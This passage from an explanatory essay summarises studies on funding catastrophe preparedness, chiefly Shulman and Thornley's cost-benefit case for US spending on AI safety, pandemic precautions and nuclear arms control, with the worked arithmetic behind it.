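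The study's case is therefore strongest for small sums. When almost nobody has worked on a problem, a little money can pay for the cheapest and most useful steps, such as making sure that governments know which foods to produce. It can also pay for research into whether a larger programme would be worthwhile. Both uses can be justified even if resilient foods are less important than AI. A companion study by Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, found similar support for preparing to live without industry, but concluded that AGI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total.

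### A case that does not depend on future generations

Governments rarely decide by asking what would be best over millions of years. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

One analysis defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, it puts the chance of such an event at 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in one during the next ten years would be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

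They then propose a set of precautions for the United States, including better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms-control measures and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that they would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

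- A global catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of people, so the precautions save about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million per life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit comes after ten years and its value falls by 7% for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion today.

Shulman and Thornley find that the benefit exceeds the cost even when they count only American lives and use assumptions unfavorable to the precautions. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. With figures they consider more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

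The weakest step is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which they illustrate but don't defend in detail. On their cautious figures, the precautions would break even at about 0.06 points, or a thirtieth of the risk for the decade. If Ord's estimates were several times too high, the precautions would have to remove a proportionally larger share of the risk to break even.

This reasoning narrows the gap between AI and nuclear war. Under Ord's estimates of existential risk, AI is a hundred times as serious as nuclear war, largely because people would probably recover from the war. Cost-benefit analysis counts the 5 billion deaths whether or not the survivors rebuild, so AI's 10% is only twice the 5% for nuclear war. The argument from fallbacks gives little reason for action to a government that considers only its present citizens, since most of the loss from a permanent catastrophe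 would fall on people not yet born.

Shulman and Thornley nevertheless think longtermists should ask governments to follow cost-benefit analysis. A policy that put the far future above everything else could justify heavy taxes and cuts to pensions for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it. They argue that following cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Refuges are an exception because they do little for people alive today. Governments should fund them only as far as citizens are willing to pay.

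Their budget also shows that the largest risk need not receive the most money. Of the roughly $320 billion they list, about $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI. They think the risk of smaller pandemics alone justifies the biological precautions. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than those precautions cost.
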